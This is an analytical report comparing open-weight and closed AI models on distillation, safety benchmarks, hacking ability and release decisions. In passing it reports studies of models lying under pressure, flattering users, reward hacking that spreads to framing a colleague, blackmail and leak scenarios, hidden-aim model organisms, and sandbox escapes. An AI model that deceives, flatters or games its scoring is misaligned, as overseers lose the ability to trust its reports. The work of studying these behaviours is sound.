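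Openness can still affect a developer's next model. Publishing the weights gives up some revenue and feedback and lets competitors study the design. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Open-weight developers also benefit from outside researchers' improvements and other companies' computers. Nobody has measured whether the gains outweigh the losses.

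Better evidence could separate these causes. The simplest approach would be to run Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open on the same private tests of reasoning and recall. Any difference would come from the changes Meta made for the release. Researchers could also compare open and closed models of the same age, size and compute, but closed developers would first have to disclose size and compute, at least in confidence to an independent tester. Any remaining lead would have to come from data, environments or feedback. Only a closed developer could isolate the effect of feedback, by training two copies of a model, one with user data and one without.

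A test of how much distillation matters may already be under way. The US agencies advised American companies to detect bulk collection and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected accounts. If these measures work and distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, those models should start to fall further behind within a few months. But in November, Washington also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so a growing lag could have either cause. If the measures against distillation are contributing, Chinese developers that rely heavily on it should fall behind faster than those that rely on it less but face the same shortage of chips.

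## What do reasoning and factual scores tell a safety evaluator?

A high reasoning or factual score means a model makes fewer mistakes. This makes it safer for people who rely on its answers, but also more useful to people who want to cause harm, and more capable if its own aims are bad. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model refuses dangerous requests, flatters its users or lies under pressure. A closed model's lead in accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether it is safer than an open-weight one.

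### Mistakes as accidental protection

Suppose a woman is settling her late father's estate and asks a chat model ten questions about his bank, the forms and the deadlines. A model that is right 70% of the time will give her about three wrong answers, while a model that is right 95% of the time will usually give her at most one.

Suppose a swindler asks the same questions so that he can write to the family as the bank's lawyer, and that any wrong detail will give him away. The chance that all ten details are right is about 3% with the weaker model (0.7¹⁰) and about 60% with the stronger one (0.95¹⁰). The improvement cuts the daughter's errors to a sixth, but it also makes the swindler about 21 times as likely to succeed. The weaker model's mistakes unintentionally protected the family. Real swindlers can check facts and real families overlook errors, so the protection would be smaller in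 practice. A model with a harmful aim of its own would benefit from accuracy in the same way, because a plan with many steps can fail at any of them.

Safety tests can count this kind of failure as restraint. AgentHarm, for example, asks a model to carry out harmful multi-step tasks with tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that its score counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models they compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that an evaluator may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped to design a weapon.

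### Safety tests that measure general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of how closely safety test scores correlate with general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests' scores. The researchers scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

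| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
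| WMDP (three fields) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test did. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without any work on safety, and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If a closed model leads an open-weight one on TruthfulQA, most of the lead may reflect the closed model's greater general ability.

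Even a test of whether a model knows its own limits can have this problem. Suppose Model A is 90% sure of each answer and is right 90% of the time, while Model B is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right with probability *p* when its confidence is *c*, then

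Brier score = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term of the Brier score, calibration error, is zero for both models. The second is 0.09 for Model A and 0.24 for Model B, so Model A looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

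The models Ren and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier and range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range than an evaluator would find among models of similar strength. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises principal component analysis for ignoring measurement error and treating all variation in scores as real ability. But random error usually weakens correlations, so it is unlikely to have produced figures above 80%.

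A single capability score also makes sense for newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a second component that distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

### What studies of 2025 and 2026 found

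Later work mostly supports a distinction that Ren and colleagues cautiously drew between tests of what a model knows and tests of how it behaves. In Wang and colleagues' study, models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were also better at telling safe from unsafe records of AI agents' actions (a correlation of 0.71). But the more capable models behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak documents (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). This second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, so the relationship is weak at best.

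*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the least safe models in the study. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, scored 1.06 points higher on capability than the open-weight Kimi K2.6 but barely higher on avoiding harm.

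However, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially closed ones. That comparison leaves out failed runs. Following instructions may also include following safety instructions, which would make this measure of capability closer to safety than a science test is.

Results in the opposite direction also need careful interpretation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the most capable models often had lower safety scores in biology. But half of the safety score rewarded wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, so a knowledgeable model was bound to lose points. When the researchers compared hazardous knowledge with refusals alone, the two looked independent.

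Factual accuracy scores don't measure honesty either. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested the two separately. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, then gave it a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that needed a flattering figure. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%).

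The −60% figure may be too strong, because a model that gave no consistent neutral answer could not lie by this definition, so some small models would look honest only because they didn't know the answers. Even so, the most accurate models weren't the most honest, and open-weight models appeared near both ends of the range. DeepSeek-V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0%. Among closed models, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

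*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from eight safety tests of up to 192 open and closed models. Describing the results took three factors: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Truthfulness and strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, so a developer could raise an average safety score just by making its model refuse more requests, harmful or not.

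### Comparing open and closed models at equal capability

Closed models often do better in raw safety comparisons. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the median violation rate was 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. The study examines model size and release date as possible reasons for the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

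An evaluator can adjust for capability by fitting a simple equation to the results:

safety score = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × closed

"Closed" is 1 for a closed model and 0 for an open-weight one. *b* is how much the safety score rises with each point of capability, and *c* is the difference in safety score between closed and open-weight models of equal capability. The next table applies this equation to the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues published scores, using GPQA as the measure of capability. Their R-Judge test measures how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones.

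| Test | 10 closed models | 8 open-weight models | Gap | Gap at equal GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 54% | 43% | 12 points | – |
| R-Judge (balanced accuracy) | 72% | 66% | 6 points | 1 point |
| AgentHarm (safety) | 60% | 51% | 9 points | 8 points |

Each extra GPQA point was associated with 0.42 more points on R-Judge, so the closed models' 12-point lead on GPQA accounts for about 5 points of their 6-point lead on R-Judge. On AgentHarm, capability explains almost none of the gap. With so few models, chance could have produced either gap, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't show that closed models are safer.

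The choice of measure also matters. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a program that labeled every record unsafe would get 50%. On R-Judge's main measure, the same program would get 0.69 out of 1, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues used a more cautious version of the adjustment. They replaced scores with ranks, combined GPQA with MMLU, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what remained. They also found large differences between developers after adjusting for capability. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results and more than half in a jailbreak test. Knowing who trained a model may therefore be more useful than knowing whether its weights are public.

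A hospital choosing between two models needs their raw safety scores, not scores adjusted for capability. It wants to know how each model will behave, and its patients benefit from a safer model even if the model is safer because it is more capable. The adjusted score is useful for judging whether a developer's safety work has achieved anything beyond general progress. The adjustment also requires open and closed models that overlap in ability. If every closed model is stronger than every open-weight one, the result depends on extending the fitted line beyond the data.

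### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers often experiment on open-weight models because they can inspect and retrain them, and hope the findings apply to the strongest closed models. According to Michaelov and colleagues, whether either kind of model is good enough depends on the aim of the research.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Sufficient | Sufficient |
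| Produce solutions that someone can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if its developer also gives fuller access to the output probabilities | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from internal calculations | Not sufficient | Sometimes, but may require the training data or code |

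Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model. They say the claim that only closed models are state of the art is itself a comparison between models, which outsiders can't make reliably while the closed systems keep changing and their components are undisclosed.

In First Proof's blind test of research mathematics, GPT-6 Astra far outperformed the system built on Kimi K3. Hidden software might explain some of the difference. That matters to a researcher who wants to explain how language models work, but it matters less to a safety evaluator, because a criminal using the product would benefit from that software too.

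Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on harm should look at the systems people actually use, and that a single demonstration of harmful behaviour can matter immediately. Such a demonstration proves that a closed system can do something dangerous. But if the system changes after testing, its earlier refusals don't show that it will still refuse, however many there were.

The lag also limits how well open models can stand in for closed ones. An open-weight model may be a reasonable substitute for a closed model from several months earlier, but researchers can't use it to study a behaviour that appears only in stronger models.

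Findings of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, did carry over. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 closed and open-weight models from seven developers. One set of 2,000 questions came from Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In the final version, published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did on general requests for advice. Both kinds of model probably behave this way because their developers train them to please users. Participants in the 2025 experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better.

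A finding about reward hacking carried over much less well. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program quit before it can fail a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in its own coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

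When the prompt described the flaws, all four models learned to exploit them. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and its combined rate was only 4% to 6.4% even in the four prompted runs that Golechha and colleagues picked out as the worst. In a second version, they taught the models about the flaws through about 70,000 invented documents. Only the OLMo models then learned to cheat, and one of them tried to frame a colleague in up to 65% of trials on one test. For two of the models, training on the documents increased misbehaviour before any practice at cheating, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

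This doesn't show that open-weight models are less prone to the problem. Golechha and colleagues had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they had to build their own tasks, and any of these differences could explain the results. A closed developer can help by rebuilding its experiment on a model that outsiders can download. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. The model was trained to exploit biases in the program that scores its answers while hiding that aim, and anyone can use it to practise detecting that aim.

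### What a score can replace, and what needs its own test

A reasoning or factual score is a fair estimate of how often a model will mislead an honest user on similar questions, as long as the evaluator also checks how often the model guesses, because general capability is a poor predictor of guessing. The score can also serve as a first filter for dangerous knowledge. WMDP scores correlate strongly with general capability, so a model with high general scores probably knows more about weapons and hacking too, which is a good reason to test it for dangerous abilities.

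A low score is a weaker reason to skip those tests. A model can be much better in one field than its average suggests, and if its weights are public, other people can train it further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after such training.

Refusal, honesty under pressure, sycophancy and a model's willingness to cause harm for its own ends need direct tests. These tests can be short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three sets of 25 questions, less than 2% of the full collection, and the short tests ranked new models much as the full ones did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. A short test has the same weaknesses as the long one it replaces, and neither has been shown to predict harm in real use. Tests of harmful tasks should also report refusals and failed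 attempts separately, because a more accurate later model may succeed where the current one fails.

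## How much warning does the lead of closed models give?

In 2026, closed models have given about four to seven months' warning of new hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, because it was so good at hacking. By the end of August, anyone could download an open-weight model that came close to it. No comparable estimate seems to exist for biology.

### The argument and its assumptions

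Suppose a closed model is the first to be able to break into a common type of server. Its developer and government testers discover this while the developer can still monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model. They alert the companies that make the server software, and the companies fix the flaws. When an open-weight model with the same ability appears months later, many of the servers it could have attacked are already secure.

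Those months are the warning time. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a similar period as an "adaptation buffer" (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). The argument depends on three assumptions:

- closed models lead in the dangerous skill itself, and not only in general ability;
- someone tests the closed model for that skill and tells the people who need to know;
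- defenders finish their preparations before the open-weight model arrives.

### The lag in hacking ability

The most detailed measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

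AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model tried it ten times. The ranges have no defenders who notice an attack and respond, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected network.

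For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. The table also includes results from CAISI and Epoch AI.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
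| AISI, 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, 32-step range | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't among the best at hacking. The better open-weight model matters more for warning time, because an attacker can choose which one to use.

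AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI had found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 figure may still be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

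The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

AISI compared models on its own tasks, while Epoch AI's estimate, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, uses a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They add that some scores rest on only a few tests.

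The two organisations also measure the lag to different end dates. AISI measures to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for about seven weeks. The lag is roughly four to six months when measured from the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. So Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

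Another estimate, which 4o4-ai reports, rated models by how long their tasks take human experts and put the open-weight GLM-5 5.7 months behind.

An open model's lag in hacking can differ from its lag in general ability. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking but about six overall.

### Biology

AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. In the closest published comparison for biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. This comparison doesn't measure how much the model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

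A lag in biology would also be harder to measure than one in cyberattacks. A computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. Companies measure help with biological weapons through uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model. To measure the lag, an evaluator would have to run the same trial with several open and closed models, which would be slow and expensive.

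Even an equal lag would probably be less useful in biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but developing a vaccine or a system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer. Toner thought in 2025 that this preparation should already have begun, because AI companies' own tests suggested that models would soon be able to help novices make known pathogens.

### Claude Mythos Preview

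Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, states that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws.

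With a lag of 4 to 10 months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August 2026 and early February 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days (a little under five months) after Anthropic's announcement.

Whether GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues found that both models were strong at building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help, and concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was 5 points behind Mythos Preview.

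The security company Irregular found a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) also notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

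In a separate test, Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This can make a model seem better at finding new flaws than it is. Irregular saw closed models draw on memory too, so it isn't clear whether this makes the measured lag too long or too short.

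Within five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but the evidence doesn't show that it had caught up by October. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo came out after these tests and may have closed more of the gap.

Closed models have also improved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws than its predecessor. If the same lag of 4 to 10 months holds, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5.2 would arrive between March and September 2027.

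### After GLM-5.3's release

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they weren't new kinds of attack. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

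The rise began shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused it. Criminals could also use closed models through resold access, in which case they wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). But he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

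GLM-5.3's first month is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, organisations in Project Glasswing had spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws. If little happened in September, that may be partly because they had used the warning time well. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so even a very capable model doesn't lead directly to widespread damage.

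### Why the next lag could be different

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to Ho's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months, in March 2027 at the earliest, but GLM-5.3 came close much sooner.

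Other tests from that summer would also have led an evaluator to expect a longer wait. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write exploits. It did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai improved it by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. A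 lag based on older models can quickly go out of date because further training can improve one dangerous skill this fast.

Open-weight developers can also lengthen the warning time by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent restrictions on their models that are best at hacking.

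A two-week delay adds little to a lag of almost five months. A longer delay would work only if every capable open-weight developer agreed to it, because the warning time ends when any one of them publishes. Some also object to restrictions in principle. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not only a few closed-model companies.

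### Models that outsiders can't test

If Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, Anthropic had it for more than six months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but the public had less than five months' warning.

Keeping a model secret gives outsiders less time to prepare for an open-weight equivalent, even though it doesn't make that equivalent arrive sooner. The loss is smaller if the developer privately tells defenders about the model before announcing it. Government testers can also help if they get early access.

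Open models need testing too, so that defenders know when the warning time has run out. The White House's voluntary framework for checking models' hacking abilities doesn't cover open models yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI does test leading open-weight models, but its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights did.

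### Getting defences to the people who need them

Finding a flaw during the warning time helps only if the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published fixes for these flaws but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each.

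A software maker that uses a closed model to find flaws also has to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Otherwise, publishing more fixes can give attackers more opportunities. Many organisations are also slow to install updates. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

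Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face, the website that hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. The Firefox result supports Papadatos when the attacker can act before the fix arrives. But a defender who can't access a restricted closed model may still be better off with an open-weight one.

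### Adaptation buffers

Toner's argument starts from the observation that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year.

A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few companies with huge data centres. But to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it would have to control a fixed level of ability that more people can afford every year. Toner thinks trying to do this indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military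 confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

Toner would instead use the delay to prepare for abilities that will spread anyway. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already called for more work on adaptation alongside limits on what models can do. Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts would therefore lengthen the buffer, as would keeping the most advanced models private for a limited time.

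Her examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building defensive software with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these only as illustrations because she is not an expert in either field.

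Mythos Preview supports part of Toner's argument. Anthropic's restriction gave selected defenders almost five months, which they used to find thousands of flaws. But five months is very little time to retrain the staff of a national power grid or replace a hospital's old computers. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, especially if several dangerous abilities arrive at once. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. There would be no warning time in that case, because people would already have the weights.

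## How should the gap inform a decision to release model weights?

The existence of a more capable closed model is a weak reason to release another model's weights. People who want to misuse AI can also use the best closed models, but those models refuse many dangerous requests, and their developers can monitor and close accounts. Developers should therefore compare a new model mainly with the best model already available to download, used with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

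### What a developer gives up

Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or monitor what people do with the model, and anyone with a copy can retrain it and remove its safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds two qualifications. A developer can get download sites to stop offering the files, which slows their spread but leaves existing copies in use. Companies that host open-weight models know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, though not of people who run the model on their own machines.

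A developer that waits too long to release model weights loses some months but can still publish them, whereas it can't undo a release, even if someone finds a dangerous use the following week. This is a good reason to wait while important tests are unfinished, but not to wait forever, since the public goes without the model's benefits in the meantime.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia adds little, however alarming its answer looks on its own. They propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse:

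1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the risk.

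Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models had already caused documented harm, non-experts could use them on an ordinary laptop, and no good defence seemed likely soon.

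The first of these conclusions is now out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. Anyone repeating the six steps today would have to start from that result.

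### "Better models are already available"

A closed model can be cheap and accessible for ordinary work while its developer blocks much of the dangerous help it could give. This weakens the common argument that a model below the closed frontier is safe to publish because people can already use something better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* builds on a similar idea. It recommends matching the checks on a release to the model's capability relative to the best closed models, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed them, and treats the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

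Suppose a developer tests its new model on one dangerous skill, and it scores 70, compared with 60 for the best open-weight model and 80 for the best closed model. Whether the new model adds to what a misuser can do depends on which models that person can already use.

| What a misuser can get today | Baseline | What the candidate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The closed model's full ability | 80 | Nothing |
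| Only 50 points' worth of help from the closed model, because of its safeguards | 60 (the open-weight model) | 10 points |
| 75 points' worth of help from the closed model, by getting round its safeguards | 75 | Nothing |
| 50 from the closed model, but 65 by combining the open-weight model with a search engine and other tools | 65 | 5 points |

The fair baseline is the highest score a misuser could reach by any route. If the closed model's safeguards work, that will usually be the score of the best open-weight model with ordinary tools. The common argument rests on the unstated assumption that the safeguards do nothing, as in the first row.

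The safeguards can fail, though. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer and recommend checking how well their protections work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Still, a closed developer that discovers such users can ban them and strengthen its safeguards. In the table's third row, that could reduce the closed model's help from 75 to 50 next month, while a published candidate's would stay at 70.

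Whether a ten-point gap matters depends on the score at which an attack becomes practical. If that score is about 65, releasing a candidate that scores 70 makes the attack practical for anyone who can run the model. If it is 90, neither the candidate nor the older open-weight model is capable enough. The rate of open-weight progress also matters. If the best open-weight score is rising by 5 points a month, somebody else will probably publish a model that scores 70 in about two months, so publishing the candidate now gives defenders about two months less to prepare.

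The closed model's lead matters to the release decision because defenders may already have used the warning time to fix weaknesses. The developer needs evidence that they did.

### When small steps add up

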